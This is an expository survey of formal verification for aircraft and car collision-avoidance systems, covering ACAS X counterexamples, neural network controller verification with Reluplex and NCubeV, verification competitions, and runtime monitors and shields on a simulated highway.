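These are shares of the points in a table, so they don't show that 7.6% of real advisories are bad. The designers placed the points closer together where small differences matter most, and many of the combinations are rare in the air.

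### A "do not climb" that leads to a near miss

In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away, straight ahead and 600 feet higher. The aircraft are closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder is descending at 25. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, at a quarter of gravity, the two outcomes are:

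| Height after 20 seconds, above the starting height | Pilot keeps climbing | Pilot follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with ACAS X | 660 ft | 68 ft |
| Intruder | 100 ft | 100 ft |
| Vertical separation | 560 ft | 32 ft |

Without the advice, the aircraft would have crossed the intruder's altitude early and passed well above it, but following the advice keeps it in the intruder's path.

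A counterexample here means that the advice can lead to a near miss if the pilot keeps following it and the intruder flies straight on, although another advisory is provably safe. ACAS X might still prevent the near miss, because it reconsiders its advice every second and may strengthen or reverse it in time. Some counterexamples are also harmless because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

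The group gave its results to the ACAS X developers. The developers had already found the "do not climb" fault in their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version. In a similar case, a major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving the timing. The group also turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the full system. Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by checking each advisory in flight with a monitor like those of ModelPlex.

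The comparison is exhaustive only for the points of the table. Most real situations lie between points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores, and the best-scoring advisory may not be the best at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. It also assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft, includes only one intruder, and leaves out the later adjustments for the ground and for coordination with an intruder that has its own collision-avoidance system. *Case Study*, an overview of aircraft proofs by the same research community, lists results for arbitrarily many aircraft, but these concern manoeuvres that researchers designed themselves.

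### Advice that a later advisory can correct

The developers objected that many of the counterexamples were false alarms. When two aircraft are still far apart, ACAS X deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. A test that requires the first advisory to be safe forever rejects this sensible behaviour.

Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe. Suppose the first advisory is to climb, and the pilot can begin to follow a second one after 5 seconds. The group calculated the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach by then, which also required limits on how hard a pilot might climb. They then applied the strongest available climb from the lowest position and the strongest available descent from the highest. If either sequence is certain to avoid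 the intruder, the first advisory is safeable.

The number of counterexamples fell from 14.95 billion to 278 million with a delay of 3 seconds before the first advisory takes effect and 5 seconds before the second. The acceleration limit was the same as before, but this test covered the whole table. Across 16 combinations of delays and acceleration limits, the number of counterexamples ranged from 32 million to 899 million, or 0.005% to 0.14% of all points.

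These counterexamples are more worrying than the earlier ones because it may already be too late to avoid the intruder after the first advisory. In one, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft below is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and is advised to maintain its descent. The strongest advisory that could follow is to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder would still be descending faster and the vertical gap would keep shrinking. The aircraft are closing at only 90 feet per second and remain within 500 feet horizontally for 7 seconds, during which the near miss occurs. An initial instruction to climb would have avoided it.

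### An intruder that may manoeuvre

All of these proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. A real pilot who sees another aircraft coming may turn, climb or descend, perhaps in the wrong direction. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, remove this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible moves.

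In the vertical version, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c, and can change its acceleration any number of times before the other pilot responds. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot's strategy cannot depend on the intruder's current acceleration. The pilot adds c to the acceleration that would have been enough before. With a required acceleration of 8 feet per second squared and c = 4, the pilot accelerates at 12. Even if the intruder accelerates at 4 in the same direction, the difference is still 8, so the old safe region remains valid if climb rates are measured relative to the intruder.

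The new theorem is also weaker in that it shows only that the pilot has some safe way of following the advice, whereas the earlier one showed that every permitted way is safe. The strategy in the proof is demanding, because the pilot continues to accelerate at c after reaching the advised rate, in case the intruder does the same. Over 20 seconds, with c = 4, that would add 80 feet per second, or 4,800 feet per minute, to the climb rate. A pilot could not count on being able to do this in a real airliner, although a gentler response may be enough against a less hostile intruder.

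The proof also assumes that the intruder's acceleration has a known limit and that the aircraft with ACAS X is more manoeuvrable, able to accelerate at the required rate plus c. It assumes that this aircraft flies straight horizontally and has exact data on the intruder's position and velocity. Cleaveland and colleagues proved a separate version in which the intruder has limited control over the horizontal closing speed, but they left horizontal manoeuvres out of the version that allows corrective advisories.

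Letting the intruder manoeuvre vertically instead of flying straight nearly doubled the time needed to check the simplest proof, from 18 seconds to 35. That proof covers a single advisory that the pilot follows for ever. The proof that allows later advisories took 23 minutes to check with vertical manoeuvres, and the group had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand.

### How likely a near miss is

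Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to calculate how often ACAS X would fail to prevent a near miss. They rebuilt the early version of ACAS X from its published design, as a model with about 4.8 million states. In the model, both aircraft change their climb rates at random. A pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one in six chance of responding each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds.

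The analysis covered encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, chosen so that a collision is likely without warnings. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near miss was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,450. When the analysis was limited to runs in which the pilot always reacts immediately, the highest probability was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 43 million. Slow or absent reactions therefore account for nearly all the near misses in the model.

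These figures depend on how finely the model divides heights and speeds. Averaging over all starting states, von Essen and Giannakopoulou obtained 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a moderately fine grid and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. Simulating nearly 39 million encounters without a grid gave about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The coarser models gave higher, more cautious figures here, but the search did not guarantee that they would.

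A finer grid did not automatically produce better advice either. When the researchers recomputed the table on finer grids with the same costs, the optimisation used the extra detail to lower the total cost, partly by giving fewer alerts, and near misses increased. After also searching for new costs, they found a table that reduced the average near-miss probability on the finest grid from 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.31 × 10⁻⁴, with only slightly more alerts.

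In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) calculated the probability of near misses and undesirable sequences of advice from every state of their model. They also identified the most likely events leading to these outcomes. They then confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

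### Where the proofs and the probabilities agree

Both approaches found situations in which ACAS X gives no warning despite the risk of a near miss. In one counterexample from the 2015 overview, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The advice is "clear of conflict", and an instruction to descend could come too late even if it were issued one second later. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found a similar gap when two aircraft fly level within 100 feet of each other's height and are less than about 12 seconds apart. But they calculated that, from any state 40 seconds out, the probability of reaching a situation where ACAS X gives no warning despite a serious risk was at most 0.3%.

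A lower count of counterexamples does not mean a lower risk, because the count measures only how often ACAS X fails to give a safe advisory when one exists. In the comparison with the safe regions, a 3-second pilot delay slightly reduced the number of counterexamples, from 15.43 billion to 14.95 billion, with the same acceleration limit. But the delay also left fewer safe alternatives, and the number of unresolvable points rose from 10.42 billion to 11.59 billion. The drop in counterexamples therefore does not contradict the probabilistic model, in which immediate reactions cut the highest risk by a factor of about 30,000.

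The approaches also make different assumptions about the intruder. In the most likely near miss with a pilot who responds promptly, the intruder first climbs faster, which leads ACAS X to advise a descent, and then slows its climb at the wrong moment. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues exclude such an intruder, while the game includes it if its accelerations stay within the limit. The probabilistic model also includes it, but the probability it assigns depends on the same random motion that the designers of ACAS X assumed. If real pilots manoeuvre differently, both the table and the calculated risk could be wrong.

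In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. Their comparisons used development versions, and none of these studies uses records of how pilots responded to ACAS X in service. The safe regions do not depend on the version, so checking a new table requires another comparison but not another proof. The comparison with run 13 took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

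## Calculated bounds on neural network controllers

A neural network controller is a trained network whose outputs choose the vehicle's actions. It accepts any value in a range, so researchers calculate what it can output over the whole range instead of testing each input. Jeannin and colleagues could use a computer to test ACAS X point by point because its table of advice has a finite number of points.

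### Pushing a range through a network

Most of the networks in this work are built from units called ReLUs. A unit adds up the values from the previous layer, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and applies the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one input and two units might be:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x ranges from 0 to 2, and an output of 1.5 or more would be dangerous. For x up to 1, the second unit gives 0, so y = x. Beyond 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1, and the network is safe. A network of 300 units is too large to check by inspection.

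Bound propagation pushes a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that the outputs cannot leave. The simplest version records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The range from −1 to 2 contains the true range but is too wide to rule out 1.5. Reaching 2 would require the first unit to give 2, which happens only at x = 2, and the second to give 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. The interval calculation treats the two units as independent, though both depend on the same x.

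Splitting the input range at 1 helps. For x from 0 to 1, the intervals give the exact range of y, 0 to 1. For x from 1 to 2, they still give too wide a range, 0 to 2, but the units there output x and x − 1. If the calculation keeps these formulas instead of their ranges, x cancels out and y is exactly 1. Combining the two halves gives the true range, 0 to 1.

A ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative has no single linear formula, but it can be bounded between two straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) is never above x/2 and never below 0 or x − 1. If y = x − ReLU(x − 1), the upper line gives y ≥ x − x/2, so y is at least 0. The lower line 0 gives only y ≤ 2, but the lower line x − 1 gives y ≤ 1, which makes splitting the problem into cases unnecessary in this example. In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the function add up from layer to layer, so the best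 tools use both techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool adjusts its lines automatically and splits the problem where they are still too loose.

### Solving for a dangerous input

A solver approaches the same question from the other end, by looking for an x between 0 and 2 that makes y at least 1.5. Each unit is either active, passing on its input unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once the solver fixes these states, only linear conditions remain:

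| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Possible x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
| inactive | active | none | none |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No row reaches 1.5, which proves the property. If the danger began at 0.5 instead, the second row would give a counterexample, such as x = 0.5. The method is exact, but each added unit doubles the number of rows, and 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

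In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of the rows. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then repairs these errors one at a time. The solver splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after the unit has needed five repairs. It also calculates bounds as it goes. In the example, x is never negative, so the first unit can be treated as active throughout and two rows disappear. On the aircraft networks the group studied, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

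### ACAS Xu, one decision at a time

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory to spare. In an early prototype, 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes replaced the table.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction in which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

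Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property, in brief | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | held in 41, unfinished in 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | held in 1, failed in 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | held in all |
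| The same for a slower intruder flying away | 42 | held in all |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | failed |
| Four properties about other regions | 1 each | held |

The group judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. The single failure near the end of the table was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

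Reluplex was a large advance in 2017. With a four-hour limit, it solved all eight of a set of easier problems, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. But its 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total.

### Why these properties did not settle the safety of a flight

The property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. If the two aircraft are at the same height, they will come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn changes the drone's heading by only about 2 degrees in that time, so the aircraft can still have a near miss even if the network satisfies the property.

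The outcome depends on what the networks advised many seconds earlier, how the drone moved in response, and how each new position changed the next advisory. A property of a single decision does not cover any of this. The ten properties also leave most combinations of position and speed unchecked.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed and the intruder flew straight. The search ran backwards from the near misses:

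1. Divide all possible near misses into small boxes of similar positions, speeds and headings. The first attempt used 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them and keep only the states in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier state remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active. In the second case, a path to a near miss exists.
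5. Replay that path with the original networks and no rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find near misses that also occurred in the replay. In one, a slow drone began turning as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. A third took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the near miss, the advice switched from weak left to strong right, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused the failure.

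Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near misses per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft started at the same height, and 0.07 when they started at different heights. The search also found more varied cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near miss, but the search found a near miss in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

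They did obtain a positive result for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The result applies only to a version of ACAS Xu that rounds its inputs to the grid. The search also checks for near misses only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks. That is twice the width of the near-miss zone, so they could pass through it unnoticed. The time between checks does not affect the near misses that the search found.

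In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) turned the problem into a series of increasingly difficult challenges for other tools. They judged the hardest, in which every quantity could vary, to be out of reach. In their simulations over the full range of speeds and headings, having the intruder turn at a constant rate raised the collision rate by a factor of roughly 50 to 75.

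### One network check for unlimited time

Checking a network's individual decisions can prove a whole flight safe if the property checked is strong enough. Genin, Papusha and colleagues illustrate this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, using a simplified game in which an intruder tries to intercept an aircraft. They call a state critical if the aircraft can still escape, but only by acting correctly now. If the aircraft starts from a state where escape is possible and its network acts correctly in every critical state, it never collides.

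They divided the states into 23.2 million boxes, of which 185,000 were critical. Their small network provably acted correctly in only 21,400 of the critical boxes, and more than 90% of the remaining critical boxes contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical box, so ordinary testing would seldom have exercised the network's decisions there.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, such as the one for the car on a line. The proof supplies an invariant, and ModelPlex supplies the monitor's test. VerSAILLE checks in advance whether the network's output passes the test in every state that satisfies the invariant, instead of running the monitor on the vehicle. If it does, the theorem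 for unlimited time covers the network, as it covers software that runs under the monitor.

The two-unit network can drive that car. Let the input x be the car's distance p from the wall, and let the output y be its speed towards the wall, so that v = −y. With T = 0.5 seconds, the test p + Tv > 0 becomes p − 0.5y > 0. For p up to 1 metre, y = p, and the left side is 0.5p, which is positive. Beyond 1 metre, y = 1, and the left side is more than 0.5. The test holds at every position, so the car never touches the wall, however long it drives. With T = 1 the test would fail, because a car starting 1 metre away would reach the wall after exactly one second.

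Realistic tests contain squared terms, as in the braking distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool NCubeV replaces each curve with a conservative approximation made of straight segments, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible violation, NCubeV finds the surrounding region in which no unit changes state. The network is a single linear formula in that region, so a solver can compare it with the original curve and remove the false alarms that the straight segments cause.

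They applied the method to neural networks for vertical collision advisories, with 270 ReLUs each, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. The intruder flew level, up to 8,000 feet above or below, between 6 and 40 seconds from a near miss. There were eight cases, one for each possible previous advisory:

- After "do not climb" or "do not descend", the networks were safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes.
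- After any of the other six advisories, they were unsafe. NCubeV listed every region of failure, between 5,259 and 49,428 per case, in 3.7 to 5.5 hours.

In one failure, the aircraft had been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network then changed the advice to a descent at the same rate, which led to a near miss 6 seconds later.

The two positive results are narrow. The analysis left out "clear of conflict", so it would not detect a network that fails to issue an alert when one is needed. A partial check of intruders that climb or descend found failures even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The negative results also need some caution, because the safe regions require each advisory to remain safe for ever, and a later advisory might correct some of the failures.

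The group also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was provably unsafe over large parts of its input range, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

### Steering by camera in fog and darkness

A network that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs. A check that lets every pixel vary freely includes images that no camera could produce. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) reduced the variation to one number.

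Four networks were trained in the driving simulator CARLA, two for a highway loop and two for an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The smallest network has 5,152 ReLUs and the largest has 101,888. The networks only steer, while a separate controller holds the car at 20 miles per hour.

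At points along each route, the simulator rendered the same view in clear conditions and, for example, in fog. The group then blended the two images pixel by pixel:

blended image = clear image + s × (fog image − clear image)

The number s sets the amount of fog, from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. For each point, the group divided this range into 16 intervals and used bound propagation to calculate how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image.

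To decide how much movement is too much, they started from the lane. It is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. A steering error of δ radians that lasts T seconds carries a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

v²T²δ / (2L)

The group set T to 1.85 seconds. With the car's wheelbase of 3.005 metres, an error of 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole 2.19 feet. They compared this limit with the steering error averaged over the lap. They also drove every case in the simulator, three laps each. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre for cars that stayed in their lane:

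| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | 1.32 ft; within limit | left lane; over limit | left lane; over limit |
| Highway, all four conditions | 0.37 ft; within limit | 0.85 ft; within limit | 0.54 ft; within limit |
| Arterial, clear images only | left lane; over limit | left lane; over limit | left lane; over limit |
| Arterial, all four conditions | 1.95 ft; over limit | 1.00 ft; over limit | 2.19 ft; within limit |

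The bounds agree with the simulated drives in ten of the twelve cases. No car left its lane when the bound was within the limit, although one used the full 2.19 feet. The other two cases disagree because the calculation lets the fog setting vary along the road in whatever pattern is worst, while a simulated lap keeps it constant. No constant setting took either of those two networks over the limit.

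The reaction time T stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose its value to match the highway laps on which cars began to leave the lane, rather than measuring it directly, so the perfect agreement on the highway is not an independent test. The arterial results are a fairer test because the group reused the same value there. The highway verdicts stay the same across a range of T values in which the highest is 1.7 times the lowest. But T is squared in the formula, so a value of 1.5 seconds would raise the limit from 0.84 to 1.28 degrees. The worst patterns of fog and night that the group found for the second arterial network would then fall within the limit.

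Averaging the error over a lap is another weakness. The car travels only about 17 metres in 1.85 seconds, so a large error on one bend could take it out of its lane while barely changing the average for a 1.4-mile lap. This may be what happened to the arterial network that had learned only from clear images, which left the lane on every lap in full fog even though its average error was 0.69 of the limit. The group instead attributes the failures to the network's worst fog setting, s = 0.41, where the error reached 1.01 of the limit. For low sun, the error was 0.37 of the limit at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. A calculation at full strength alone would therefore have passed both cases, but the errors at intermediate settings don't explain the failed laps, because those laps were simulated at full strength. The group had also tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this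 rejected networks that drive well.

The blend assumes that intermediate conditions look like mixtures of the two end images. But real fog hides distant objects before near ones, and a blend of day and night shows faint headlights in weak daylight instead of dusk. Such differences can change the network's response. A standard fog formula reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the group abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. They left driving at intermediate strengths for later work, so nobody yet knows whether the failures between clear and full fog would happen on a simulated road.

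### Competitions, and verdicts that depend on rounding

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared network verifiers on the same problems and equally priced hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 sets of problems in the main track. By July 2026, the competition had grown to 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all.

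The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then used bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. The competition includes 186 problems from the original ten properties and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas the first attempts took from seconds to days. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the problems about it concern small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, so each result covers a tiny part of what a vehicle's camera might see. Teuber and colleagues had to cover every state in the invariant, and they handled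 networks of up to 270 ReLUs.

Rounding can change a verification result when a network's output is close to the limit, because the output can depend on the order in which a program adds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. The same input may therefore break a rule in one program and satisfy it in another.

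Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran each counterexample in one fixed program. Those that violated the property exactly counted as refutations. Those with outputs within 0.0001 of a violation still earned the tool its points but could not overrule another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases may still change status on different software.

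Rounding errors can also make a proof wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error regularly and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee a correct answer. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

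## One highway-driving problem attempted by several methods

The evidence so far comes from different vehicles, so it is hard to tell whether one method found more than another because it was better or because its problem was easier. In June 2025, several teams presented work on the same problem at ABZ, a conference on rigorous methods for designing software. Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk had written the specification, which described a car on a simulated highway. The teams used different networks and tests, but their work is still the closest thing to a controlled comparison of these methods.

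### The car, the simulator and the supplied networks

A neural network drives one car among others that all travel in the same direction. At each decision it receives the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest cars ahead, up to 200 metres away. It then speeds up, slows down or idles (keeps its current speed). On a road with several lanes it can also change lanes. The main requirement is that the car never collides.

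The cars move in a simulator called highway-env. The networks learn there by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues describe the two kinds of network that came with the case study in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. The base network received rewards for speed and for keeping to the right lane, and penalties for collisions. The adversarial network received rewards for speed, collisions and frequent lane changes, so it is a severe test for any safeguard.

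### A "brake" command that speeds the car up

Prebet and colleagues proved their braking rule for this case study and then asked whether a network follows it. They first found that the supplied networks did not control the car as the specification describes. In the specification, the brake command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then brings the car to that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, the brake command lowers the target to 15 and the car accelerates. The command to go faster can slow the car for the same reason.

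The braking proof does not apply to such a car. The team therefore switched the simulator to a setting where the network chooses the acceleration directly, and trained new networks that brake, idle or accelerate. All their results are for these networks, driving behind another car in a single lane.

### The first network

The first network had two layers of 256 units and did not crash in 1,000 simulated drives in ordinary traffic. For a road with two cars, the team then used the verifier NCubeV to compare the network's choices with the proved condition in every state from which braking could still prevent a crash.

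In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs, which together contain every violation. In each region, the network idles or accelerates when the condition requires it to brake. Each region comes with a sample input, and the team started simulated drives from these inputs. They observed 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

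A violation does not always lead to a crash, because the condition requires enough room for the hardest braking possible for the front car. In highway-env, the other cars are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. These cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond when a car does.

It had also learned to rely on full-power braking because the car always braked that way in training, but the specification allows the available braking to be weaker. With the figures from the earlier highway example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 56 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² and in 90 metres at 5 m/s².

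The team then tested the network with both conditions changed, so that the front car made emergency stops and the network's car had only the guaranteed braking. The network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives, although every drive began in a state from which braking could have prevented a crash.

### No crash in 1,000 drives, but 11,059 unsafe regions

The team changed the training for the second network by starting 80% of the drives from states in which a crash was avoidable and adding a 15% chance, at each decision, that a car would begin an emergency stop. They assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². They also cut the network to two layers of 16 units to make it quicker to verify.

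This network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car. But NCubeV, this time checking roads with two to five cars, returned 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Drives starting from the sample inputs produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

Both results can be true because they cover different situations. The test drives began where the simulator placed the cars, and Prebet and colleagues suspect that it uses only a small part of the permitted starting states. NCubeV checked every permitted combination of positions and speeds, including rare ones. Even in situations the simulator does produce, 1,000 drives can miss a rare failure. If one drive in 10,000 ended in a crash, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 drives.

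As with the ACAS X counterexamples, the number of regions does not measure how often the network would crash. The drop from 14,917 to 11,059 regions also does not show how much the network improved, because the two checks covered different numbers of cars and made different assumptions about the brakes. The fall from 996 crashes to none in test drives behind a braking car is better evidence of improvement, though the second network also had stronger brakes.

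The check on the second network also assumed that each car further ahead is slower than the one in front of it. This excludes a queue in which the third car has stopped and the second is about to run into it.

### Crashes that vanish with finer steps

The team replayed the second network's crashes with the car braking from the start. According to the theorem, this should have prevented every crash, but the car still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 behind a braking car.

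The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. It advances the cars in short steps using Euler's method, which in its simplest form assumes that a car keeps the speed it had at the start of each step. This overestimates how far a braking car travels. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 10 metres, but Euler's method gives 10.5 metres with ten steps per second and 10.05 metres with a hundred. An error of this kind can produce a collision in the simulation when the cars should narrowly miss each other.

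Using finer steps eliminated these false crashes, so the arithmetic explains why braking sometimes seemed to fail. Almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

### Overriding an action or choosing the next best

An unsafe network can still drive if a safeguard checks its actions. Prebet and colleagues tried two safeguards on the first network, both based on the condition that ModelPlex derived from their proof. A monitor replaces any unsafe action with braking. A shield removes the unsafe actions from the list and lets the network take its highest-ranked remaining action.

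The difference matters at intermediate distances. In the earlier highway example, a car with a gap of 100 metres is allowed to idle but not to accelerate at 5 m/s². If the network ranks accelerating first, idling second and braking third, the monitor makes the car brake, while the shield makes it idle.

The table gives the average reward and the number of crashes in 1,000 drives. The figures for ordinary traffic come from the slides Prebet and colleagues presented at the conference.

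| Traffic | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63; no crashes | 16.72; no crashes | 17.63; no crashes |
| Front car makes emergency stops | 5.44; 996 crashes | 16.47; no crashes | 16.47; no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not reduce it. The two did equally well behind a braking car, presumably because braking is then usually the only safe choice. The shielded car idled in 6.3% of its decisions, and the monitored car never idled.

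The team describe these crashes as provably avoided, but the evidence is partly experimental, because the simulator does not move the cars exactly as the proof assumes. Such a shield normally also checks whether its surroundings match the model, and stops intervening when they don't. In early trials, the simulator differed from the model so much that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. The team reduced the check to whether braking could still prevent a crash. Even then, they had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the limit. They also reduced the traffic to get enough suitable starting states, so the trial does not cover crowded roads.

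*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), by other researchers, uses both approaches as baselines for a new training method. One tries the network's actions in order of estimated value until it finds a safe one. The other hands control to the Intelligent Driver Model, the rule-based driver that also controls the surrounding traffic in highway-env.

### An enforcer written as rules

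Bombarda and colleagues left the supplied networks as they were and wrote a program that corrects their actions. They used Asmeta, a set of tools for models made of rules of the form "if this condition is true, make this change". They tried four versions:

- "super safe" brakes unless there is enough room for the worst case, with the network's car at top speed and the car in front standing still;
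- "safe" brakes if the gap is below the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires at the current speeds;
- "faster" adds a rule that speeds the car up when the gap is well above that distance;
- "keep right" adds a rule that moves the car to the right whenever that lane is free.

They ran 50 drives of up to 100 simulated seconds for each combination of network, road and enforcer. With one decision per second, the results included:

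| Network and road | Enforcer | Crashes | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, one lane | none | 0 | 0.97 km |
| Base, one lane | super safe | 0 | 0.08 km |
| Base, one lane | safe | 0 | 0.89 km |
| Base, one lane | faster | 0 | 1.44 km |
| Adversarial, one lane | none | 50 | 0.08 km |
| Adversarial, one lane | faster | 0 | 1.47 km |
| Base, three lanes | none | 4 | 1.97 km |
| Base, three lanes | keep right | 0 | 2.01 km |
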